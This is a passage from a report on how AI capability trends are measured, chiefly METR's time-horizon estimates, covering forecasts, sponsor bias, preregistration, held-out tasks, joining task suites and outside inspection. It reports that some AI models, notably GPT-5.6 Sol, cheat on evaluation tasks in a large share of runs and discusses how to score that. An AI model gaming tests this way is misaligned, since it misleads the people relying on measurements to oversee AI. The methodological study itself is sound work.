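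When a measurement is very uncertain, the measuring group's choices can decide whether a forecast looks right. For example, METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol differ only in how METR scored cheating. The lowest, 11.3 hours, is less than half of Cotra's January median. The middle one is well above her January range but below her revised forecast, and only the highest exceeds the revised forecast. METR avoided favouring any forecast by publishing all three values and endorsing none.

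Other forecasters also build on METR's measurements. Witkin quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, as calling METR's benchmark the best one available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In turn, a METR researcher published a simplified version of AI Futures' model for estimating when AI will automate nearly all AI research, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR has also run its own forecasting study, described in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*.

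Similar forecast dates from METR's researchers and AI Futures would not independently confirm METR's trend. If METR overestimated the lengths of its longest tasks, every forecast that extrapolates its horizons would contain the same error. Each additional forecast would make the trend look better supported without adding measurements.

### The direction of METR's revisions

If METR were biased toward fast progress, its revisions should make progress look faster more often than slower. The table lists the main revisions of 2026, as well as the alternatives that Barry published in his note for METR, which did not change the official chart.

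| Change | Status | Effect on recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| TH1.1 task suite, January | Adopted | Faster |
| Removal of the regularisation penalty, March | Adopted | Slightly slower |
| Barry's alternative curves, March | Published as a note | Mostly slower |
| Barry's correction for noisy human times, March | Published as a note | Slower |

The table leaves out METR's November suite, TH2, for lack of a like-for-like comparison with the old one.

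The two adopted changes went in opposite directions, but this is almost no evidence about whether the group is biased. Two revisions would go in opposite directions 50% of the time for an unbiased group, and 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) for a group so biased that 70% of its revisions made progress look faster. It would take nearly 50 independent revisions to tell these two groups apart reliably.

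Barry's note is better evidence of good faith, because in it METR listed many reasons to think its own recent time horizon estimates were too high and gave the size of each effect. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI similarly reported how often their test for acceleration gave false positives. A group trying to exaggerate progress would have little reason to publish either result.

But counting revisions misses any bias in the original design, because there is no earlier version to compare it with. It also misses analyses that nobody ran. If METR's researchers looked for mistakes only when progress seemed too slow, they might honestly correct every mistake they found and still overestimate the speed of progress.

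### What is known from medicine

Medical research has much better evidence on whether sponsors affect results. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that evaluates medical evidence. The papers compared drug and device studies with and without industry sponsors. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the treatment worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. For example, if half of the studies without industry sponsors reported that the treatment worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

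Standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well on them as the others, and reported better blinding. A sponsor can influence a result in less visible ways, such as choosing a weak treatment for comparison or leaving an unfavourable study unpublished. So the technical quality of METR's and Epoch AI's work is reassuring but does not rule out bias.

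FrontierMath is the case here most like a sponsored drug trial, because OpenAI paid for a test of its own product. METR takes no such payments, and it measures models from competing companies, so favouring one company would be unlikely to please them all. The medical evidence also concerns whether a single treatment works, whereas this report concerns the rate of progress. An unfair advantage for OpenAI's models on FrontierMath would distort comparisons between companies, but it would distort the trend only if the advantage grew or OpenAI's share of the leading models changed.

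### Why the same groups do all three

People who build a measure usually know its weaknesses best. METR's staff found the error in their own fit, and they knew which human times were estimates and which tasks had confusing instructions. Cotra discounted the result for Claude Opus 4.6 because she knew how rough many of the human times were. A forecaster who saw only the chart could easily have taken that result literally.

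Cost limits who can measure how long people take on long tasks. Witkin reports that METR paid the people it timed on HCAST tasks $50 to $100 an hour before bonuses. At those rates, the 2,529 hours of human attempts behind METR's 2025 paper would cost about $126,000 to $253,000, which a large university grant could cover. But timing three people on each of a hundred 100-hour tasks would take 30,000 hours and cost $1.5 million to $3 million, even if nobody failed. Few academic groups could afford that, and the AI companies that can have a larger stake in the result.

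Access to data is even harder to replace than funding. Nguyen and Fithian could improve on METR's curves because METR had published its data, but they had to accept its estimates of how long the tasks take humans. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat the analysis of Anthropic's research with the same evidence. Excluding groups with conflicts of interest would therefore leave almost nobody to make these measurements, and the companies would supply most of the remaining numbers.

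## Analysis plans fixed in advance, held-out tasks and outside checks

Researchers in other fields also measure things they hope or fear to find. They have developed safeguards that work even when nobody is neutral, though each catches only some errors. Researchers can publish their analysis plan before they have the data (preregistration), hide some test items from anyone who might train or tune on them, release their data for others to re-analyse, or have a second group build its own test.

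### Evidence from medicine and psychology

The best-known evidence for preregistration comes from heart disease trials. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure used to judge whether a treatment worked. Around 2000, researchers were first required to register that outcome in advance. Only 2 of the 25 later trials (8%) found such a benefit.

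Twelve of those 25 trials did report a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they could have reported about half of the trials as successes, close to the earlier rate.

This before-and-after comparison can't prove that registration caused the drop. Ordinary care had also improved, for example, which made it harder for later treatments to show a benefit over it. But the use of placebos did not change between the two periods, and company co-sponsorship made no difference to the results, so neither explains the drop.

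METR's trend has no primary outcome. An analyst can estimate it in 288 ways by combining two success thresholds, four curves, three starting years, three ways of scoring cheating, all tasks or only private ones, and human times with or without a noise correction. Many of these would give nearly the same doubling time, but an analyst who looked at all 288 could pick one from either end of the range and defend every choice behind it.

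Honest analysts can also get very different results from the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 football players and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players, to 2.93, almost three times the odds, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a significant positive effect. The teams used 21 different sets of control variables, and neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs explained the spread.

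If one of those teams had preregistered its analysis, it would still have produced just one of the 29 answers, and not necessarily the best. Preregistration stops analysts from choosing a method for the result it gives, but measuring how much the choice of method matters requires many analyses of the same data.

### Preregistered work on AI

Preregistration is more common in experiments on people who use AI than in benchmark research. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work with or without help from language models. The main outcome was completing the whole workflow, which 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group with only the internet managed to do. The paper reports no significant difference. A pooled analysis of the separate tasks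 suggests that AI may have helped somewhat, but the paper labels that analysis as post hoc. Without a registered outcome, the more favourable result could easily have been presented as the main finding.

In the work covered so far on AI capability trends, the closest example of an analysis plan fixed beforehand is Epoch AI's comparison of growth curves. Epoch AI chose the main test period in advance but could already see the data.

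METR published its method in March 2025 and then applied it to later AI models, as it notes in its announcement of TH1.1. This gave it something like a plan fixed in advance, since the threshold, the curve and the weighting of tasks were public before GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 came out. The method did not specify which starting year to emphasise, when to change the tasks, or what to do when an AI model cheats in a large share of its runs, and these choices have moved the recent trend most.

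Even a complete plan would not have revealed METR's regularisation error, because the plan would have included the penalty, and following it would have meant keeping the mistake. METR was right to correct it. In such a case, a plan obliges researchers to publish the result under both the old rule and the new one.

### How a held-out set wears out

Held-out tasks help prevent companies from training on the test and the measuring group from tuning its procedure to it. To avoid such tuning, METR chooses the scaffold on a small development set before it runs the larger test set. The separation is imperfect because METR says it often has to restart the full runs, sometimes to fix tasks. Staff are more likely to notice a broken task when a strong AI model fails it than when a weak one does. If METR repaired tasks only after strong models failed them and did not re-test older models, the repairs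 would help the newest models most.

METR keeps most of its tasks private to prevent AI models from being trained on them. It asks people not to train on the public ones, according to Barry's note for METR, but this request is hard to enforce. Private tasks also pass through the computers of whoever hosts the AI model METR is testing. For open-weight AI models, whose files anyone can download, METR uses only hosting companies that agree to retain no data.

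ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, deals with this by keeping two hidden sets. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has a semi-private set of 120 puzzles for testing commercial AI models over the internet, so the developers' servers receive the puzzles. Another 120 are fully private, and ARC Prize uses them only in a contest where entries run offline. ARC Prize tested people on the puzzles to make the sets similar in difficulty. Without that step, a lower score on hidden puzzles could mean either that an AI model had memorised the public ones or that the hidden ones were harder.

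Scores can also leak information about hidden tasks. ARC Prize's technical report on its 2024 contest warned that the 100 private puzzles of the first version had been in use for years and that contestants had received around 10,000 scores on them. If 1,000 entries could each solve half of all such puzzles, with independent luck, the best would be expected to score about 66 out of 100. Real entries share methods, so luck would matter less, but the top score would still overstate that entry's ability.

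METR's tasks wear out more slowly in this respect because it usually publishes one result per AI model.

### Open data and a second set of tasks

METR publishes its analysis code and the data from both TH1 and TH1.1. Nguyen and Fithian used them to repeat Barry's comparison of curves with a wider range of tests, and the logistic curve with a shared slope beat METR's standard curve on 11 of the 12 tests. ErnestScribbler found that METR's confidence intervals for horizons should be 14% wider to allow for uncertainty in the human times. These analyses didn't need METR's cooperation, but they couldn't check whether a task was fair or its recorded length was right.

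An outside group could check the lengths at a modest cost. TH1.1 has 26 tasks of eight hours or more whose lengths are estimates. By Barry's measurements, an estimate has a typical error of 1.05 on the scale of natural logarithms, and a single successful human attempt has one of 0.78. If the group obtained one success on each task, its average difference from METR's estimates would have a standard error of

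√(1.05² + 0.78²)/√26

or about 0.26. A tendency to rate these tasks at twice their real length would produce a difference of ln 2, or 0.69, which is 2.7 standard errors. With 16-hour attempts, half of them successful, this would take about 830 hours and cost roughly $40,000 to $80,000 at the hourly rates Witkin reports. It could cost much more if most people fail, and leaving out their failures would bias the result.

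A group that writes its own tasks tests more of METR's choices at once, as AISI did with hacking. If its trend differs from METR's, though, the reason is hard to identify because the tasks, the people timed and the scoring all differ. To help find the reason, each group could time people on a sample of the other's tasks and run the same AI models on them.

Such checks cannot make the tasks representative of real work. To do that, researchers have to define which work the tasks should represent and then sample from it. METR said in January that updating its suite had shown the importance of defining the distribution of tasks it wanted to measure. Mertens and colleagues came closer by starting from a government list of occupational tasks, but their short scenarios left out much of the work.

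### A sample plan for a horizon trend

Researchers could use the plan below to analyze the next two years of a trend like METR's. Choosing the exact numbers in the plan matters less than publishing them before the results.

| Item | Rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Success threshold | 50% for the main trend, with 80% as a secondary result | Reporting whichever horizon grew faster |
| Curve | Logistic with one slope for all AI models, re-estimated once a year | Noise in one AI model's slope distorting its horizon |
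| Start date | January 2024 for describing the past; the plan's publication date for testing a forecast | Starting the line at a run of low points |
| AI models | The main releases of a fixed list of companies, whether or not they set records | Lucky scores deciding which AI models count |
| Cheating | Counts as failure, with the result of discarding those runs alongside | Choosing a rule after seeing the horizons it gives |
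| Task lengths | Fixed before any AI model runs, with the same noise correction for every AI model | Overrated long tasks lengthening the newest horizons |
| Solved tasks | Retire whole ranges of task length, never single tasks | Keeping only tasks that are unusually hard for their length |
| Change of suite | Run at least eight AI models, old and new, on both suites | Mistaking a change of tasks for a change of pace |
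| Upper limit | Publish only a lower bound above a stated length | Unreliable readings setting the slope |

A higher threshold would suit many users better, but METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could make the result unreliable. A drawback of the shared slope is that each new AI model changes it slightly, which also changes the horizons of all older models, so the plan re-estimates the slope only once a year.

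The plan has two start dates because only AI models released after a forecast can test it fairly, and such a test takes time. If the noise is half a doubling per AI model, as in the earlier example of starting years, six AI models over one year would separate a doubling time of 110 days from one of 207 days by 2.2 standard errors. Nine models over 18 months would separate them by four standard errors, but would separate 110 days from 89 days by only two.

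METR's policy is to publish an AI model's horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. This protects well against hiding unwelcome results, but METR still judges which estimates qualify. Under the plan, METR would also identify every AI model on the fixed list that lacks a value and explain why.

The rule on cheating matters most for AI models that cheat often, like GPT-5.6 Sol. Ideally, the people who judge suspicious runs would not know which model produced them, though they may recognize the model by its style.

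Removing single tasks once AI models solve them would bias the horizon down. Suppose an AI model solves 10 of 20 two-hour tasks and the group removes those 10. The next AI model could solve all 10 removed tasks and 4 of the remaining 10. Its true success rate would be 70%, but the group would record 40%. Retiring all tasks in a range of lengths avoids this, because the decision does not depend on which tasks within the range the AI models solved.

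### Joining an old suite to a new one

When a group changes its tasks, it needs AI models with results on both suites to convert old horizons into new ones. A simple conversion is

log₂ H_new = a + b·log₂ H_old

This has the same form as the length-dependent error H = c·h^k, so growth looks faster on the new suite if b is above 1.

Fitting this line to the seven AI models whose TH1 and TH1.1 horizons the report compared earlier gives b = 1.26, with a standard error of about 0.07. With only the five AI models from 2025, b is 1.03, with a standard error of 0.14. An analyst who had tested just those five would have concluded that TH1.1 makes every horizon about 23% longer. That conversion gives 6.6 minutes for the first GPT-4, but its measured horizon on TH1.1 is 3.5 minutes. The two GPT-4 versions supply nearly all the evidence that the new suite stretches the scale, and one of them was close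 to being withdrawn when METR tested it.

METR's combined trend since 2019 switches from TH1 to TH1.1 at GPT-4 without converting between the two suites. Lee gives GPT-3.5 a horizon of about 30 seconds. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the horizon doubled 3.4 times on TH1 but only 2.8 times in the combined series. The switch makes growth before March 2023 look slower, so later growth looks more like an acceleration. The conversion formula is not a very reliable fix, because the oldest models have far shorter horizons than any model METR ran on both suites.

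Because withdrawals are predictable, a group can prepare by running each AI model on draft tasks for the next suite while the model is still available. It can also store open-weight AI models and test them again whenever the suite changes. METR's chart includes several, such as DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss-120b. These usually trail the best closed AI models, so they can link results from the old and new suites better in the middle of the scale than at the top.

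### When a suite fills up too soon

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), published within weeks of the TH1.1 suite, described that suite as nearly saturated. A plan that assumed one set of tasks for two years would have failed before the end of spring. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' November report, which ends with "getting harder to measure", refers to the same problem.

Researchers can still specify in the plan when to stop trusting a suite. They might set the limit at the task length where fewer than ten tasks remain that the leading AI model usually fails. Above that limit, they would record a horizon as "at least 16 hours", for example, which statisticians call a censored reading. The trend fit then uses the probability that the horizon is 16 hours or more, instead of a made-up exact value. This keeps the strongest AI models in the data without letting a reading of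 30 or 300 hours determine the slope. It also makes the estimate of the recent trend less precise, reflecting the limits of what the tasks can measure.

A group that starts writing replacement tasks after AI models have saturated the old ones will choose the new tasks knowing which ones the newest models fail. If it keeps mainly those, the new time horizon estimates will be too short. It could reduce that risk by first deciding the mix of subjects and task lengths, then timing people on the tasks before running any AI model.

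### Secret tasks and outside inspection

Keeping tasks hidden protects against companies training on them, but it also means critics can't check them for faults. Faults are common. Between TH1 and TH1.1, METR removed 15 of 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, nearly a third of the suite in total, mostly because of confusing instructions, scoring errors or openings for cheating. Outside readers might have found some of these faults earlier if the tasks had been public.

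A group can soften this conflict by publishing tasks when it retires them, so that critics can judge how reliable the old results were. However, later AI models may train on the published tasks, which would make them useless for linking the next suite to the old one. Releasing only a random half would give critics tasks to inspect and keep the other half usable for that link. For tasks still in use, reviewers from outside the group could inspect a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. The group could also publish a cryptographic hash of each task, a short code computed from the task file that changes if anyone alters the file. Readers could later use the hashes to confirm that the tasks had stayed the same, but not to judge whether the tasks were any good.

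Company confidentiality is harder to manage because the measuring group does not control it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that some of Anthropic's redactions are difficult even to describe without revealing what they cover. It also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the redactions especially frustrated critics who already doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. A sceptic of rapid AI takeoff complained that the report "is missing too much".

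Preregistration could partly make up for secrecy. Before entering a company, METR could publish a list of the evidence it plans to examine and the results that would count for or against acceleration. Readers could then compare the list with the final report. METR's table of evidence it could and could not discuss serves a similar purpose, but METR drew it up after seeing the evidence.

### Forecasts registered before the measurement

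A dated public forecast can't be adjusted once the result is known. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and 80 subject experts forecast AI results among other things. By 2025, the institute could check four of the AI questions, including when an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. Both groups had expected slower progress. The institute now regularly surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters about AI, which is building a longer record of forecasts to check.

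Four questions about related benchmarks are a small sample, and one surprise could affect them all. One advantage was that the forecasters had no say in the scores. METR staff are less independent when they forecast METR's own horizons, but registering their forecasts still helps. If the forecasts are public before an AI model is tested, outsiders can check whether later decisions about cheating or broken tasks tend to move the result toward the forecasts.

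A horizon forecast also has to specify the task suite. Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 predates TH2, and a 24-hour horizon on TH1.1 could be much longer or shorter on TH2. In an informal poll, METR employees tried to get around this by assuming that METR would still report something comparable at the end of the year. A safer forecast would specify a suite, a scoring rule for cheating, a date, and how to settle the question if the suite can no longer measure the horizon.
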